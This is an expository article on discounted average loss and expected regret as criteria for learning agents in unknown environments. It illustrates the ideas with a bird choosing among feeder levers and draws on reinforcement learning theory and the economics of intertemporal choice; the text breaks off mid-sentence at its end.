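# Discounted Loss and Expected Regret as a Criterion for Agents in Unknown Environments

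## Agents, environments and losses

Expected regret measures how well an agent learns. It compares the agent's loss in an environment with the loss of the best strategy for that environment. It is used in reinforcement learning theory, the mathematical study of agents that learn by acting and observing the results. An agent that acts forever accumulates infinite loss under almost any strategy, so the comparison uses weighted averages of loss, in which later rounds count for less. A strategy is good by this criterion if its regret goes to zero as the weights become more even, in every environment that the agent must be ready for.

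Suppose a bird steps on one of three levers each round, forever. Each lever has a fixed probability of releasing seeds from a feeder, and otherwise nothing happens. A bird that knew these probabilities would step on the best lever every time. This bird doesn't know them, so it has to spend some rounds learning them. A fair score for its strategy has to allow for those rounds while still marking down a bird that never learns.

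The example comes from Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which summarizes classical reinforcement learning theory to prepare readers for infra-Bayesianism. Most of the definitions below follow Gelb's.

### Rounds, histories and policies

Time runs in rounds, numbered t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. In each round the agent takes an action a from a finite set A, then receives an observation o from a finite set O. For the bird, A contains the three levers and O contains "seeds" and "no seeds". Nothing ever resets, whereas a program that plays repeated games of Go starts each one from the same empty board.

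A history is the finite sequence of actions and observations so far. It is empty before the first round. Each of the bird's rounds can go in six ways (three levers, two outcomes), so there are 36 possible histories of two rounds and 6ⁿ of n rounds.

An environment is a rule μ that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the action just taken. Suppose that Lever 1 gives seeds with probability 0.9, Lever 2 with probability 0.5 and Lever 3 with probability 0.3. These probabilities don't depend on the history, so μ(seeds | h, Lever 1) = 0.9 for every history h. The definition also allows probabilities that do depend on the history. For example, a lever might give seeds with probability 1 if the bird last visited another lever, and with probability 0.5 if it last visited the same one.

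A policy is a rule π that gives the probability of each next action, given the history. "Always step on Lever 3" is a poor policy, but it is a policy. Gelb's more thoughtful bird flips a coin between Levers 1 and 2 in the first round. In each later round, it calculates the percentage of visits to each lever that have brought seeds. It steps on the lever with the highest percentage two thirds of the time, and otherwise picks any of the three at random.

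A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. One multiplies along the sequence, taking the factors for actions from π and the factors for observations from μ:

P(a₀o₀a₁o₁) = π(a₀) · μ(o₀ | a₀) · π(a₁ | a₀o₀) · μ(o₁ | a₀o₀, a₁)

Take the history in which the bird steps on Lever 1 and gets seeds, then steps on Lever 1 again and gets none.

- The coin picks Lever 1 with probability 0.5.
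- Lever 1 gives seeds with probability 0.9.
- Lever 1 now has the only record, a perfect one, so the bird returns to it two thirds of the time by preference. A random pick lands on it in a third of the remaining cases. Together that makes 2/3 + 1/3 · 1/3 = 7/9.
- Lever 1 gives no seeds with probability 0.1.

The product is 0.5 · 0.9 · 7/9 · 0.1 = 0.035. A bird that always steps on Lever 1 would have the same history with probability 0.09, and a bird that always steps on Lever 3 would never have it. The same multiplication works for any number of rounds. A single infinite sequence usually has probability zero, but the probabilities of the finite histories determine exactly one probability distribution over infinite sequences, so we can speak of expected values over an endless run under a given policy.

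The definition of an environment assumes that the rule μ depends on the agent's actions but not on the policy that produced them. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, point out that this assumption fails when other parties anticipate the agent, as human drivers do when they learn how an autonomous car tends to drive. The classical theory covers only environments that do not anticipate the agent, such as the bird's feeder.

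### Loss

A loss function expresses the agent's preferences among observations as numbers. For the bird, a round with seeds has loss 0 and a round without has loss 1. In the environment above, the expected loss of Gelb's bird in its first round is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.1 for a bird that chose Lever 1.

In general, the loss in a round may depend on the whole history up to and including that round, but simpler forms are common. Gelb mostly lets it depend on the latest observation. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) lets it depend on both the latest action and the latest observation, which suits repeated games where the observation is the opponent's move. The choice matters little, because if the loss can take only finitely many values, one can write its value into the observation.

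The loss must stay within fixed limits. If a fourth lever caused a loss of 2 with probability 1/2, a loss of 4 with probability 1/4, a loss of 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end, each possibility would add 1 to the expected loss, which would therefore be infinite. This is the St. Petersburg paradox with losses in place of winnings; its usual form is a gamble with an infinite expected prize. A bird that stepped on this lever in every round would have infinite expected loss, but so would a bird with a one-in-a-million chance of stepping on it once in its life. The two would get the same score despite the obvious difference in their behavior.

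Any bounded loss can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the raw losses run from m to M, subtracting m and dividing by M − m gives the rescaled loss. This changes every policy's score in the same way, so the order of the policies stays the same. Rewards need no separate treatment because a reward is a loss with its sign reversed. On the scale from 0 to 1, the loss is 1 minus the reward.

A loss that depends on histories can depend only on what the agent does and observes. This is enough for a bird that wants seeds, but Vanessa Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023* (2023) that an agent may well care about things it never observes directly, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria, and that humans are arguably agents of this kind. Kosoy lists this as an open problem for the theory.

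### What the agent does not know

The bird doesn't know the seed probabilities we have used so far. The theory describes this ignorance with a hypothesis class, the set of environments in which the agent is required to do well. Suppose the bird's designer knows that the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 but not which lever has which. There are six ways to assign them, so the hypothesis class has six members. If the designer knows only that each lever has some fixed probability, the class contains one environment for every triple of numbers between 0 and 1. Matolcsi usually takes the class to be finite or countably infinite (its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Allowing only fractions as probabilities would make this class countably infinite.

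A larger class of environments is more demanding, because the agent must handle all of them with a single policy, without knowing which one it is in.

A prior is a probability distribution over the hypothesis class that expresses how plausible each environment is before the first round. Suppose the bird gives each of the six assignments a prior probability of 1/6, so that Lever 1 has a one in three chance of being the best lever. The bird then plays the two rounds from before, both on Lever 1, and gets seeds in the first but not the second. If Lever 1 gives seeds with probability p, the probability of these results is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.9, 0.25 for p = 0.5 and 0.21 for p = 0.3. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Lever 1 is the best falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.21), or about 16%. The bird should now expect seeds with probability 0.49 from Lever 1 and 0.61 from each of the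 two untried levers.

Gelb's bird, which chooses using only the percentages, would most likely stay with Lever 1 at this point. That is the right choice in this environment, but the bird would be just as likely to stay after the same two results in an environment where Lever 1 was the worst.

Every policy for an unknown environment must balance exploration (acting to find out how good the options are) and exploitation (taking the option that looks best on present knowledge). It can do too much of either. For example, a hungry bird might try levers at random until one gives seeds, then stay on that lever forever. It would settle on Lever 1 with probability 0.9/1.7, or 53%. In the other 47% of cases, it would settle on a worse lever and never learn of its mistake. Its average long-run loss would be about 0.32 per round, against 0.1 for a bird that knows the probabilities.

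Gelb's bird makes the opposite mistake and explores too much. It keeps trying all three levers, so its percentages approach the true ones and it eventually finds that Lever 1 is the best. But it goes on picking at random in a third of all rounds, even when it has nothing left to learn. It therefore steps on Lever 1 in 7/9 of rounds and on each of the others in 1/9, and its long-run loss averages about 0.21 per round. To get this average down to 0.1, a bird has to keep exploring, but less and less often.

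### Bandits and decision processes

How hard it is to learn depends on how the environment uses the history. The simplest kind makes no use of it at all.

**Bandits.** In a bandit, the probability of each observation depends only on the action in the same round. The name comes from slot machines, which are also called one-armed bandits. The bird's feeder is a bandit with three arms. Since earlier rounds don't affect later ones, the order of the results carries no information. Aryal and colleagues note in describing their program that one can reduce the history to two counts for each arm, the number of pulls and the number of successes. No choice does lasting damage, because the next round has the same arms with the same probabilities.

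**Markov decision processes.** A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a state. The state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state, and the agent can see which state it is in. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. In the example of the levers that work better after an absence, the state is the lever the bird visited last. A bird that stays on one lever gets seeds half the time, but a bird that alternates between two levers gets them every time. No fixed ranking of the levers would reveal this, because all three are equally good and the result depends on where the bird has just been.

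In a **partially observed MDP**, the states are hidden, and the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. Suppose that a wheel behind the feeder has four positions and turns one notch per round. Lever 1 always gives seeds when the wheel is in the fourth position and never otherwise. Lever 2 gives seeds half the time in any position, and Lever 3 never does. The state consists of the wheel's position and whether seeds have just fallen, but the bird can see only the seeds. It does best by stepping on Lever 1 until seeds fall, then repeating a cycle of three rounds on Lever 2 and one on Lever 1. This lowers the average loss to 0.375, compared with 0.5 for Lever 2 alone. A bird that looked only at its latest observation could not do this, which is why a policy is defined to depend on the whole history. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the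 state.

The order of generality holds for processes with finitely many states. If infinitely many states are allowed, MDPs already cover every environment. Gelb shows that one can turn any environment into an MDP by taking the histories as states, so that each round leads to a history one round longer. No state then occurs twice, so an agent can never return to a state and use what it learned there.

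That is one reason the theory often assumes that environments are communicating, meaning that every state can be reached from every other. In Matolcsi's version, for any two states, some policy must eventually lead from the first to the second with probability 1. The levers that need a rest satisfy this condition, since the bird can enter any state by stepping on the corresponding lever. The wheel does too, because it keeps turning and Lever 2 produces both outcomes at every position. A feeder with a lever that permanently jams the whole machine does not satisfy the condition.

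### Where the criterion comes from

Theorists of bandits and reinforcement learning have long evaluated algorithms by their regret, and a typical theorem puts an upper bound on it. Kosoy calls such bounds the most common type of guarantee in reinforcement learning that holds for each environment separately. Kosoy's *Learning Theoretic Agenda Reading List* includes work in this tradition, from a 2005 paper by Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour on learning without resets to a 2023 paper by Foster, Golowich and Han.

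Kosoy's own use of the criterion dates back to a 2018 research programme that aims at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, motivated by AI safety. The programme starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which puts a prior on all computable environments and does as well as possible on average over them. Such an agent can still do badly in the environment it is actually in, and Kosoy wanted a guarantee for that environment.

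Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a framework for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. In 2023, Matolcsi set out the classical criterion to examine how much infra-Bayesianism improves on it. Gelb's 2025 account is the second part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of posts that explains the classical notions and then generalises them.

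## Discounted average loss in place of an infinite total

The sum of a policy's losses is useless as a score for an agent that never stops. Suppose one bird loses exactly 0.1 in every round and another loses exactly 0.2. After 100 rounds their totals are 10 and 20, and after a million rounds they are 100,000 and 200,000. The first bird is always ahead, but over an endless run both totals are infinite, and so is the total of a bird that never gets a seed.

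Economists ran into the same problem when they asked how much of its income a nation should save if it expects to go on forever. Chakravarty (1960), in *On the Existence of an Optimum Savings Program*, observed that if every plan brings infinite total utility, the plans can't be ranked by their totals, so it makes no sense to search for the plan with the highest total. The choice is still easy if one plan beats the others at every moment, as with the two birds. It gets difficult when a plan is worse at first and better later, as usually happens when an agent has to learn.

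### The formula

Learning theory replaces the total with the discounted average loss:

L_γ = (1 − γ) · [ℓ(0) + γ·ℓ(1) + γ²·ℓ(2) + γ³·ℓ(3) + …]

Here ℓ(t) is the loss in round t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1.

The powers of γ make the sum finite. At γ = 0.99, the first four rounds have weights 1, 0.99, 0.9801 and about 0.9703, and the weights of all rounds add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. Since no loss is greater than 1, the sum in the brackets can't exceed 100. This is another reason for keeping losses within fixed limits. If the loss doubled every round, each term would be 1.98 times the one before, and the sum would be infinite.

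The factor (1 − γ) turns the sum into an average by making the weights add up to 1. A constant loss of 0.1 gives a sum of 0.1/(1 − γ), so L_γ is 0.1 for every γ, and a constant loss of 0.2 gives 0.2. Without the factor, the two birds would score 10 and 20 at γ = 0.99 and 100 and 200 at γ = 0.999, and their scores would grow without bound as γ approached 1. The factor doesn't change which policy is best at a given γ, but it makes scores at different values of γ comparable. It also keeps L_γ between 0 and 1, which several proofs in Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* rely on.

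The losses in a run are random, so L_γ is random too. Replacing each round's loss in the formula with its expected loss gives the expected value of L_γ. A bird that always steps on Lever 1 has an expected loss of 0.1 per round, so its expected L_γ is also 0.1. At γ = 0.99, its actual L_γ typically differs from this by about 0.02.

### The effective horizon

The first n rounds carry 1 − γⁿ of the total weight. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 rounds carry 63% of it, the first 300 carry 95% and the first 460 carry 99%. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 rounds here. For any γ close to 1, the rounds up to the effective horizon carry about 63% of the weight. Later rounds carry the rest, and each has less weight than the one before.

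The effective horizon determines how long an agent should be willing to wait for an improvement. Suppose a feeder has only two levers. The easy lever gives seeds half the time. The stiff lever gives nothing the first 100 times the bird steps on it, then gives seeds 90% of the time. A bird that always uses the easy lever has an expected L_γ of 0.5 for every γ. A bird that always uses the stiff lever has a loss of 1 for 100 rounds and an expected loss of 0.1 from then on, so its expected L_γ is 1 − 0.9·γ¹⁰⁰.

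| γ | Effective horizon | Weight on the first 100 rounds | Expected L_γ, stiff lever | Expected L_γ, easy lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | over 99.9% | 1.000 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 63% | 0.671 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 10% | 0.186 | 0.5 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 rounds | 1% | 0.109 | 0.5 |

The two levers are equally good at γ ≈ 0.994, an effective horizon of about 171 rounds. The bird should use the easy lever if its horizon is shorter than this and the stiff lever if it is longer.

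### Discounting as a risk of death

The formula also describes an agent that may die at any time. Gelb motivates discounting with a bird that doesn't know when it will die. The bird has reason to value early seeds more than late ones, since it may die before it gets the late ones.

Suppose the bird always plays round 0, and after each round it survives to the next with probability γ. It is then alive in round t with probability γᵗ. Its expected total loss is the sum of γᵗ·ℓ(t) over all rounds, which is the sum in the brackets above. Its expected lifetime is the sum of γᵗ, which equals the effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds, or 100 rounds when γ = 0.99. Dividing the expected total loss by the expected lifetime gives L_γ.

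L_γ differs from the expected value of the bird's average loss per round over its life. Suppose the bird has a loss of 1 in round 0 and no losses after that. At γ = 0.99, L_γ is 0.01, but averaging the loss within each possible life and then taking the expected value of those averages gives about 0.047. Short lives raise the second figure, because a bird that dies after one round has an average loss of 1.

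The equivalence also requires the risk of death to be the same in every round, whatever the bird does. If one lever attracted cats, γ could not represent the danger, and the environment would have to include it, for example as a state in which the loss is 1 forever.

### A fixed end date

A simpler repair is to compare ordinary totals over only the first T rounds, but the result depends on the choice of T. Over T rounds, the expected loss is 100 + 0.1·(T − 100) for the stiff lever and 0.5·T for the easy lever, so the stiff lever is better only if T is above 225. If the bird lives forever, there is no obvious value of T to choose. Chakravarty mentions that the economist Roy Harrod got an end date by assuming that an atomic explosion would destroy the world after some long but finite time.

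Someone has to choose γ too, and the choice affects which lever the bird should pull. But an end date also gets closer every round, which can change the bird's decision. If T is 1,000, the bird should start on the stiff lever in round 0. If it still hasn't tried that lever by round 800, it has only 200 rounds left and should leave the lever alone. A discounting bird has the same effective horizon in round 800 as in round 0, so its decision doesn't depend on the round.

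An end date also makes it hard to say what the agent's position in the last round is worth. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey considered a man who lives for exactly T years. If T is large, the man saves at first and later runs down his capital as the end approaches, which Ramsey calls "splashing". To calculate the details, Ramsey has to know how much the man wants to leave to his heirs. Chakravarty objects that, for a nation, one can't value the capital that remains at T without considering what happens after T, in which case T is not really the end.

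Trying to eliminate T by letting it grow without limit can fail, as Chakravarty shows with a savings model by Jan Tinbergen. The longer the horizon in that model, the longer it is optimal to put off consumption. In the limit, the nation consumes the bare minimum forever, which is the worst outcome available.

The same thing can happen to a bird that can wait as long as it likes before opening a feeder. Its loss is 1 per round while it waits. If it opens the feeder after waiting n rounds, its loss is 1/(n + 1) in every round from then on. The best plan for 100 rounds is to wait 9 rounds, for a total loss of 18.1. The best plan for 10,000 rounds is to wait 99 rounds, for a total loss of about 198. As the number of rounds T grows, so does the best waiting time, and the limit of these plans is to wait forever, with a loss of 1 in every round.

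Discounting gives a definite answer for each γ. At γ = 0.99, it is equally good to wait 9 or 10 rounds. This waiting time grows as γ approaches 1, which is one reason the criterion allows a different policy for each γ.

### Comparing running totals

Ramsey avoids the infinite total while giving every year the same weight. He assumes that enjoyment has a highest obtainable rate, which he calls Bliss, and adds up how far each year falls short of it. If a nation reaches Bliss in a finite time, this sum is finite, and the best plan minimizes it. For the bird in the three-lever environment, the same method would subtract 0.1 from each round's expected loss, since no policy can bring that loss below 0.1.

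The sum is finite only if the shortfall shrinks to zero fast enough. Chakravarty gives an example in which consumption grows steadily and enjoyment approaches Bliss, but the total shortfall is still infinite. A learner's total shortfall can also be infinite. Suppose a bird uses Lever 2 in round t with probability 1/(t + 1), to check whether it has improved, and otherwise uses Lever 1. Each check adds an expected 0.4 to the total shortfall, which is about 3 after 1,000 rounds and about 5.8 after a million, and grows without limit. A bird that checked twice as often after the first few rounds would also have an infinite shortfall, so the two birds couldn't be ranked by their totals.

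The overtaking criterion avoids infinite sums. It goes back to von Weizsäcker's *Existence of Optimal Programs of Accumulation for an Infinite Time Horizon* (1965), and Jonsson and Voorneveld's *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (2018) states it for utilities. For losses, one stream is at least as good as another if, from some round onwards, its running total is never higher. This ranks the constant losses of 0.1 and 0.2 correctly. It also ranks the stiff lever above the easy one, because the stiff lever's expected running total is lower from round 225 onwards.

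Unlike the overtaking criterion, David Gale's catching-up criterion of 1967 disregards a lead that shrinks to zero. Compare the losses 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on with the same losses delayed by one round (0, 1/2, 1/4 and so on). Both streams add up to 1. The delayed stream always has the lower running total, so the overtaking criterion ranks it as better. The gap between the running totals tends to zero, so the catching-up criterion ranks the two streams as equal.

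Neither criterion can rank every pair of streams. Suppose a punctual feeder gives a full portion in round 0, nothing in round 1, and keeps alternating. A late feeder gives half a portion in round 0, then starts the same cycle in round 1.

- The punctual feeder's losses are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, … and its running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, …
- The late feeder's losses are 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, … and its running totals are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, …

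The lead changes every round, always by the same amount, so neither feeder permanently overtakes or catches up with the other. Jonsson and Voorneveld show that this happens whenever the extra first entry is strictly between 0 and 1.

The discounted average does rank the two feeders. L_γ is γ/(1 + γ) for the punctual feeder and higher by (1 − γ)²/(2(1 + γ)) for the late feeder. This difference is positive at every γ, so the punctual feeder always scores better. At γ = 0.5 the scores are 0.333 and 0.417. At γ = 0.99 they differ by only 0.000025.

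Discounting always produces an answer, but the answer can depend on γ. If the late feeder's first portion is a little larger, so that the first loss is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the punctual feeder is better when γ is below 2/3 and the late feeder when γ is above 2/3.

### Is the agent really impatient?

The usual objection to discounting is that it makes the agent impatient, whether or not the agent has a reason to be. At γ = 0.99, a stream with a loss of 1 in round 0 and no other losses has an L_γ of 0.01. Moving the loss to round 1 lowers L_γ to 0.0099, so an agent that minimises L_γ prefers the later loss, even though the losses are otherwise the same.

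This is hard to avoid without giving up something else. Ideally, a stream that is better in some round and worse in none would rank higher, and exchanging the losses of two rounds would make no difference. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) recounts that rankings of all streams satisfying both conditions exist, but none can be described explicitly. The proof that they exist requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without constructing them. An explicit ranking that satisfies both conditions must therefore leave some pairs unranked, as the overtaking criterion does. L_γ ranks every pair but violates the second condition.

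In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans (1960) derived impatience, the preference for having good things early, instead of assuming it. His simple assumptions included that the score of an endless consumption programme is continuous and stationary. Stationarity means that if two programmes begin with the same round, removing that round from both doesn't change which is better. He proved that these assumptions imply some impatience, at least for certain broad classes of programmes.

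There is a good argument for an agent that discounts to use the same γ in every round. Ramsey noted that a varying discount rate would make people at different dates disagree about the same choice. Suppose a bird gives a loss t rounds away the weight 1/(t + 1)². In round 0, it chooses between a loss of 0.5 in round 10 and a loss of 0.6 in round 11. The weighted losses are 0.00413 and 0.00417, so it plans to take the loss in round 10. When round 10 arrives, the weighted losses are 0.5 and 0.15, so the bird prefers to wait until round 11. This reversal can't happen when the weights are powers of γ, because each round of delay always multiplies the weight by γ.

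Ramsey disliked discounting in general, calling it "ethically indefensible" and blaming it on "weakness of the imagination", but he worked out its consequences in the second part of his paper. In his example, enjoyment today counts twice as much as the same enjoyment a century later, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.993 per year and an effective horizon of about 145 years.

Before he wrote the paper, Ramsey had taken a different view in an after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private society at Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) favour the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that Ramsey was expressing his personal discount rate in the talk, whereas the paper was about the rate a society should use. A nation that discounts gives less weight to people who are born later. Ramsey's ethical objection is much weaker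 for a single bird, because all the rounds belong to the same bird.

Even for a society, the mathematics limits which weights are possible. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans tried different discount rates in a simple model of economic growth that added up the welfare per head of each generation. He found that zero was the lowest rate for which a best path exists, so later generations could be weighted equally with earlier ones but not more heavily. This is a problem for anyone who wants to count each person equally in a population that grows forever, because later generations are larger and would need greater weights.

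For a single agent, the remaining objection is that L_γ may misrepresent what the agent wants. If a bird cares equally about every round, the stiff lever is better, since it is ahead from round 225 onwards by a growing margin. At γ = 0.99, the easy lever still has the lower L_γ.

The answer depends on what γ is for. Gelb describes discounting both as a choice that makes strategies more or less farsighted and as a mathematical trick that keeps the total loss finite. When γ represents a preference or a risk, its value is a fact about the agent. A bird that survives each round with probability 0.99 is right to use the easy lever even if it is not impatient, because it may not live long enough to benefit from the stiff one. (Ramsey assumed such risks away, and considered wars and earthquakes his most serious omission.) When γ is only a mathematical device, no particular value is correct, so we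 should ask which policies do well as γ approaches 1 rather than rely on the result at γ = 0.99 alone.

The regret criterion uses γ mainly as a device, considering a series of increasingly patient agents as γ approaches 1. This avoids the objection that a fixed value such as 0.99 is arbitrary, but the series is not quite the same as an agent that cares equally about all rounds. That agent would have γ = 1, where the formula multiplies zero by a sum that is usually infinite and so gives no score.

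The bird that can wait before opening its feeder shows that the problem goes beyond notation. If the bird cares equally about every round, waiting n + 1 rounds is better than waiting n for every n, because the lower loss in all later rounds eventually makes up for the extra wait. Yet waiting forever is the worst plan. The overtaking criterion ranks all these plans, but none of them is best. For any γ below 1 there is a best plan, because distant rounds have almost no weight. At γ = 0.99, for example, all the rounds after the first 460 together change L_γ by less than 0.01. For this reason, learning theorists usually assume either a discount or a finite horizon, and they have far fewer results for agents with neither.

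## Letting the discount factor approach 1

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to spend some rounds learning about it, and at any fixed γ those rounds have a fixed weight in its discounted loss. Suppose a bird spends 1,000 rounds working out which lever is best, gets no seeds in that time, and never has another loss. Its L_γ is the weight of the first 1,000 rounds, which is 1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰.

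| γ | Effective horizon | Price of 1,000 rounds at loss 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | over 0.999 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 0.63 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 rounds | 0.095 |
| 0.99999 | 100,000 rounds | 0.01 |

The discounted loss from n rounds of exploration is at most n(1 − γ), and it is close to that when n is much smaller than the effective horizon. Once the horizon is that long, making it ten times longer reduces the loss from the same exploration to about a tenth.

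At a fixed γ, no policy can reduce the expected regret to zero. Across the six environments that assign the seed probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 to the three levers, the bird's expected loss in round 0 averages 0.433, whichever lever it picks. A bird that knew the assignment would have an expected loss of 0.1. At γ = 0.99, this difference in the first round alone adds 0.0033 to the average L_γ.

One could allow a small regret at a fixed γ, but any such allowance is too small for some larger class of environments. Suppose there are 1,000 levers, of which one always gives seeds and the others never do. The bird can do no better than try a new lever each round until seeds fall. Averaged over the possible positions of the good lever, its L_γ is 0.90 at γ = 0.99 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99999, while a bird that knew the position would have no losses. With enough levers, every policy does badly at any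 fixed γ, so the criterion uses the limit as γ approaches 1.

The agent can explore for longer as γ approaches 1, as long as exploration takes up a shrinking share of the horizon. For example, 100 rounds of exploration add about 0.01 to the discounted loss at γ = 0.9999, while 1,000 rounds add about 0.001 at γ = 0.999999.

### Losses that vanish in the limit

A loss of 1 in round t adds (1 − γ)γᵗ to L_γ. This is at most 1 − γ, so it tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The total added by any fixed, finite number of such rounds also tends to zero.

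Differences in timing can also disappear as γ approaches 1. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an L_γ of 1/(1 + γ), and the punctual feeder's stream of 0, 1, 0, 1, … has γ/(1 + γ). At γ = 0.99 these are 0.5025 and 0.4975, and both tend to 1/2. Reordering a stream leaves its long-run average unchanged if no loss moves by more than some fixed number of rounds, but other reorderings can change it. For example, rearranging 1, 0, 1, 0, … so that two 0s come before each 1 uses every loss exactly once and lowers the average to 1/3. *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) claims that no reordering can change the average, which is too strong.

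There is a good case that an agent that cares equally about all rounds should be indifferent to every finite loss, because any permanent improvement eventually outweighs it. For example, an improvement of 0.001 per round makes up for a million rounds at loss 1 after a billion rounds, with infinitely many rounds still to come. This indifference also makes the criterion possible to satisfy. Learning nearly always involves some loss, so nearly every learner would fail a criterion that allowed none.

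However, almost any amount of waste can leave the limit unchanged. A bird that sits still for a billion rounds before it touches a lever has the same limit as a bird that starts at once and then behaves identically. Yet the second bird is better off in many rounds and worse off in none. If the birds live for only a million rounds, the first one never eats. So a policy can do well in the limit and still be useless at every horizon anyone cares about. This objection seems decisive against ranking policies by the limit alone, but it has less force against using the limit as a minimum test of whether an agent learns at all, which is how the regret criterion uses it.

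There are also finer tests. If one divides the difference between two values of L_γ by 1 − γ before taking the limit, finite losses reappear. For the two alternating streams the result is 1/2, or half a round's worth of loss. Denis describes a whole ladder of such tests, known as n-discount optimality, with n = −1, 0, 1 and so on. The test at step n divides the difference by (1 − γ)ⁿ⁺¹:

- At n = −1, only the limit of L_γ counts.
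- At n = 0, the test also compares the policies' bias, the total by which their losses exceed the long-run average.
- At n = 1, even the date of a single loss matters. Moving a loss of 1 from round 0 to round 1 lowers L_γ by (1 − γ)², too little to show up at n = 0.

### The long-run average

A simpler way to weigh all rounds equally is to take the plain average of the first n losses, Aₙ, and let n grow. For bounded losses, if either Aₙ converges as n grows or the discounted average converges as the discount factor approaches 1, so does the other, and to the same value. *A uniform Tauberian theorem in optimal control* (Oliu Barton and Vigeral, 2010) quotes this result, which Hardy and Littlewood proved in 1914.

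One direction is easy to see, because L_γ is itself a weighted average of the plain averages:

L_γ = (1 − γ)² · [A₁ + 2γ·A₂ + 3γ²·A₃ + …]

The weights add up to 1. For the bird that may die after any round, the weight on Aₙ is the probability that it lives exactly n rounds, multiplied by n and divided by its expected lifetime. At γ = 0.9999, the first 1,000 plain averages have a combined weight of only 0.005, a total that tends to zero as γ approaches 1. If all the later averages are close to 0.3, L_γ must be too.

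The converse is harder to prove and can fail when losses are unbounded. For the losses 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, the plain average keeps alternating between about 1/2 and −1/2, but L_γ is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)², which tends to 0 as γ approaches 1.

Even when losses are bounded, L_γ need not have a limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose a stream is divided into blocks that end after 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 rounds, and so on, each number being the square of the one before. The losses are all 0 in the first block, all 1 in the second, and continue to alternate. Later blocks are so much longer than everything before them that, by the end of each one, the plain average is close to that block's loss. L_γ is also close to that loss when the effective horizon lies well inside the block, so both keep moving between values near 0 and values near 1.

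| Rounds in the block | Loss | Plain average at its end | Effective horizon | L_γ at this horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 255 | 1 | 0.945 | 64 | 0.79 |
| 256 to 65,535 | 0 | 0.004 | 4,096 | 0.057 |
| 65,536 to about 4.3 billion | 1 | 0.99998 | about 16.8 million | 0.996 |

*Examples concerning Abel and Cesàro limits* (Bishop, Feinberg and Zhang, 2013) uses blocks whose lengths are factorials to prove that both averages can keep swinging between 0 and 1 forever. Its second example shows that the two averages can also swing by different amounts. There the loss is 0 from round k! until just before round 2·k!, for every k, and 1 otherwise. The plain average drops to about 1/2 at the end of each run of 0s, but L_γ has a lower limit of 3/4 as γ approaches 1, because the rounds from n until just before 2n have a combined weight of γⁿ − γ²ⁿ, which can't exceed 1/4.

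A bird can produce any of these streams by switching, on the right schedule, between a lever that always gives seeds and one that never does. Its L_γ then has no limit as γ approaches 1, but only because its policy is odd. The best policy for that feeder has zero loss at every γ. If the feeder instead follows the schedule whatever the bird does, L_γ has no limit under any policy. But all policies then have the same L_γ at each γ, so the difference between any policy and the best one is zero. The regret criterion requires only this difference to converge.

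### When the best policy changes with γ

Hardy and Littlewood's theorem applies to one fixed stream of losses. The lowest loss an agent can achieve is harder to analyze, because the policy that achieves it may depend on γ and on the number of rounds.

For example, a feeder might store one portion of seeds for every round the bird waits before opening it. Once the bird opens it, the feeder gives one portion per round until the store is empty, and never gives seeds again. A bird that waits n rounds has n losses of 1, then n losses of 0, then losses of 1 forever.

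Over T rounds, the best plan is to wait for half of them and eat for the other half, which gives a plain average loss of 1/2. With discounting, if the bird waits n rounds, L_γ is 1 − γⁿ + γ²ⁿ. This is lowest, at about 3/4, when γⁿ is about 1/2. At γ = 0.99 the bird should wait 69 rounds. So the best achievable plain average tends to 1/2 as T grows, but the best achievable discounted average tends to a different limit, 3/4, as γ approaches 1.

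Lehrer and Sorin studied a setting where an agent chooses the next state in each round and has a bounded loss that depends on the state. Their 1992 result, as Oliu Barton and Vigeral recount it, is that if either the lowest plain average loss or the lowest discounted average loss converges uniformly, meaning at a common rate for all starting states, then so does the other, and the limits are equal.

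The storing feeder violates the condition. If the feeder is already open and has m portions left, the long-run loss is 1, but the average over T rounds stays at 0 until T exceeds m. Since m has no upper bound, no single rate of convergence holds for every state.

Bishop and colleagues cite a proof by Feinberg that, in decision processes with finitely many states, the best achievable plain and discounted averages always agree in the limit.

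### One policy for every γ close to 1

For finite Markov decision processes, one can say more. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out the standard definitions in terms of rewards. In terms of losses, they are as follows:

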